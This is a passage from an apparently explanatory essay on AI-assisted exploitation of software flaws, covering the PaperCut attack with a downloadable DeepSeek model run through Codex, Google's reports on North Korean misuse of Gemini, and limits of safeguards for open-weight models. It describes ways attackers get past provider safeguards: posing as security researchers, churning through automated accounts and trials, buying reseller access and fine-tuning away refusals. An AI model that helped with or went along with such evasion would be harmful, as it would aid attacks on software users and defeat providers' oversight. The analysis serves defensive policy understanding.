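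Shorter embargoes may be unavoidable. An agent that can find a flaw from a rumour could often have found it without one, with more work, so waiting was probably less safe than developers thought. The PHP developers had about two months between discovery and release. The flaw may have stayed secret for nearly all of that time, but nobody can be sure that the attempt on 17 October was the first.

### Who can get a capable model

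The PaperCut attacker's agents ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download. The attacker did not have access to Mythos Preview or anything like it. To turn the model into an agent, the attacker used OpenAI's Codex, which can also run other companies' models, so OpenAI's safeguards had no effect on which tasks the model would carry out.

This limits what restrictions on the best models can achieve. Exploiting Firefox required Anthropic's strongest model, and keeping that model away from criminals probably protected Firefox's users for a while. Turning a published patch for the print server PaperCut into an attack was much easier, and a freely available model did it in an afternoon. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had failed in government tests in July, but defenders who found that reassuring would have been wrong about PaperCut by the end of August.

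Companies that run their models on their own servers have more control, because they can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that a North Korean group had sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. That much activity is hard to hide from the company that runs the model. Another group told Gemini to act as a security expert and presented its search for flaws as research. This pretence is hard to detect because genuine researchers ask similar questions.

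Closing accounts has a limited effect too. Google found that attackers keep their access to paid models by registering accounts automatically, abusing free trials and switching to a new account when they lose the old one. Some buy anonymous access from resellers. These methods take money and effort, so closing accounts may still deter amateurs. The November system used several leading commercial models and others that ran on the attacker's own machines, so its operator would probably have lost little if one company had cut off access.

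Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can monitor its users or withdraw it. Users can also train the model further until it stops refusing requests. The developer can therefore best limit misuse before release, by controlling what the model learns.

A developer could, for example, leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. If skill at exploitation comes mostly from general programming skill, as it did with Mythos Preview, this would probably remove only part of the model's ability to write exploits. Removing more of that ability would probably make the model worse at reading and repairing code, which is what most of its users want it for. Leaving the material out would also affect defenders who download the model, many of whom have nothing better. Madhavapeddy was working with his own Claude subscription and a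 DeepSeek model, and asked in his post whether Project Glasswing could give the OCaml developers access.
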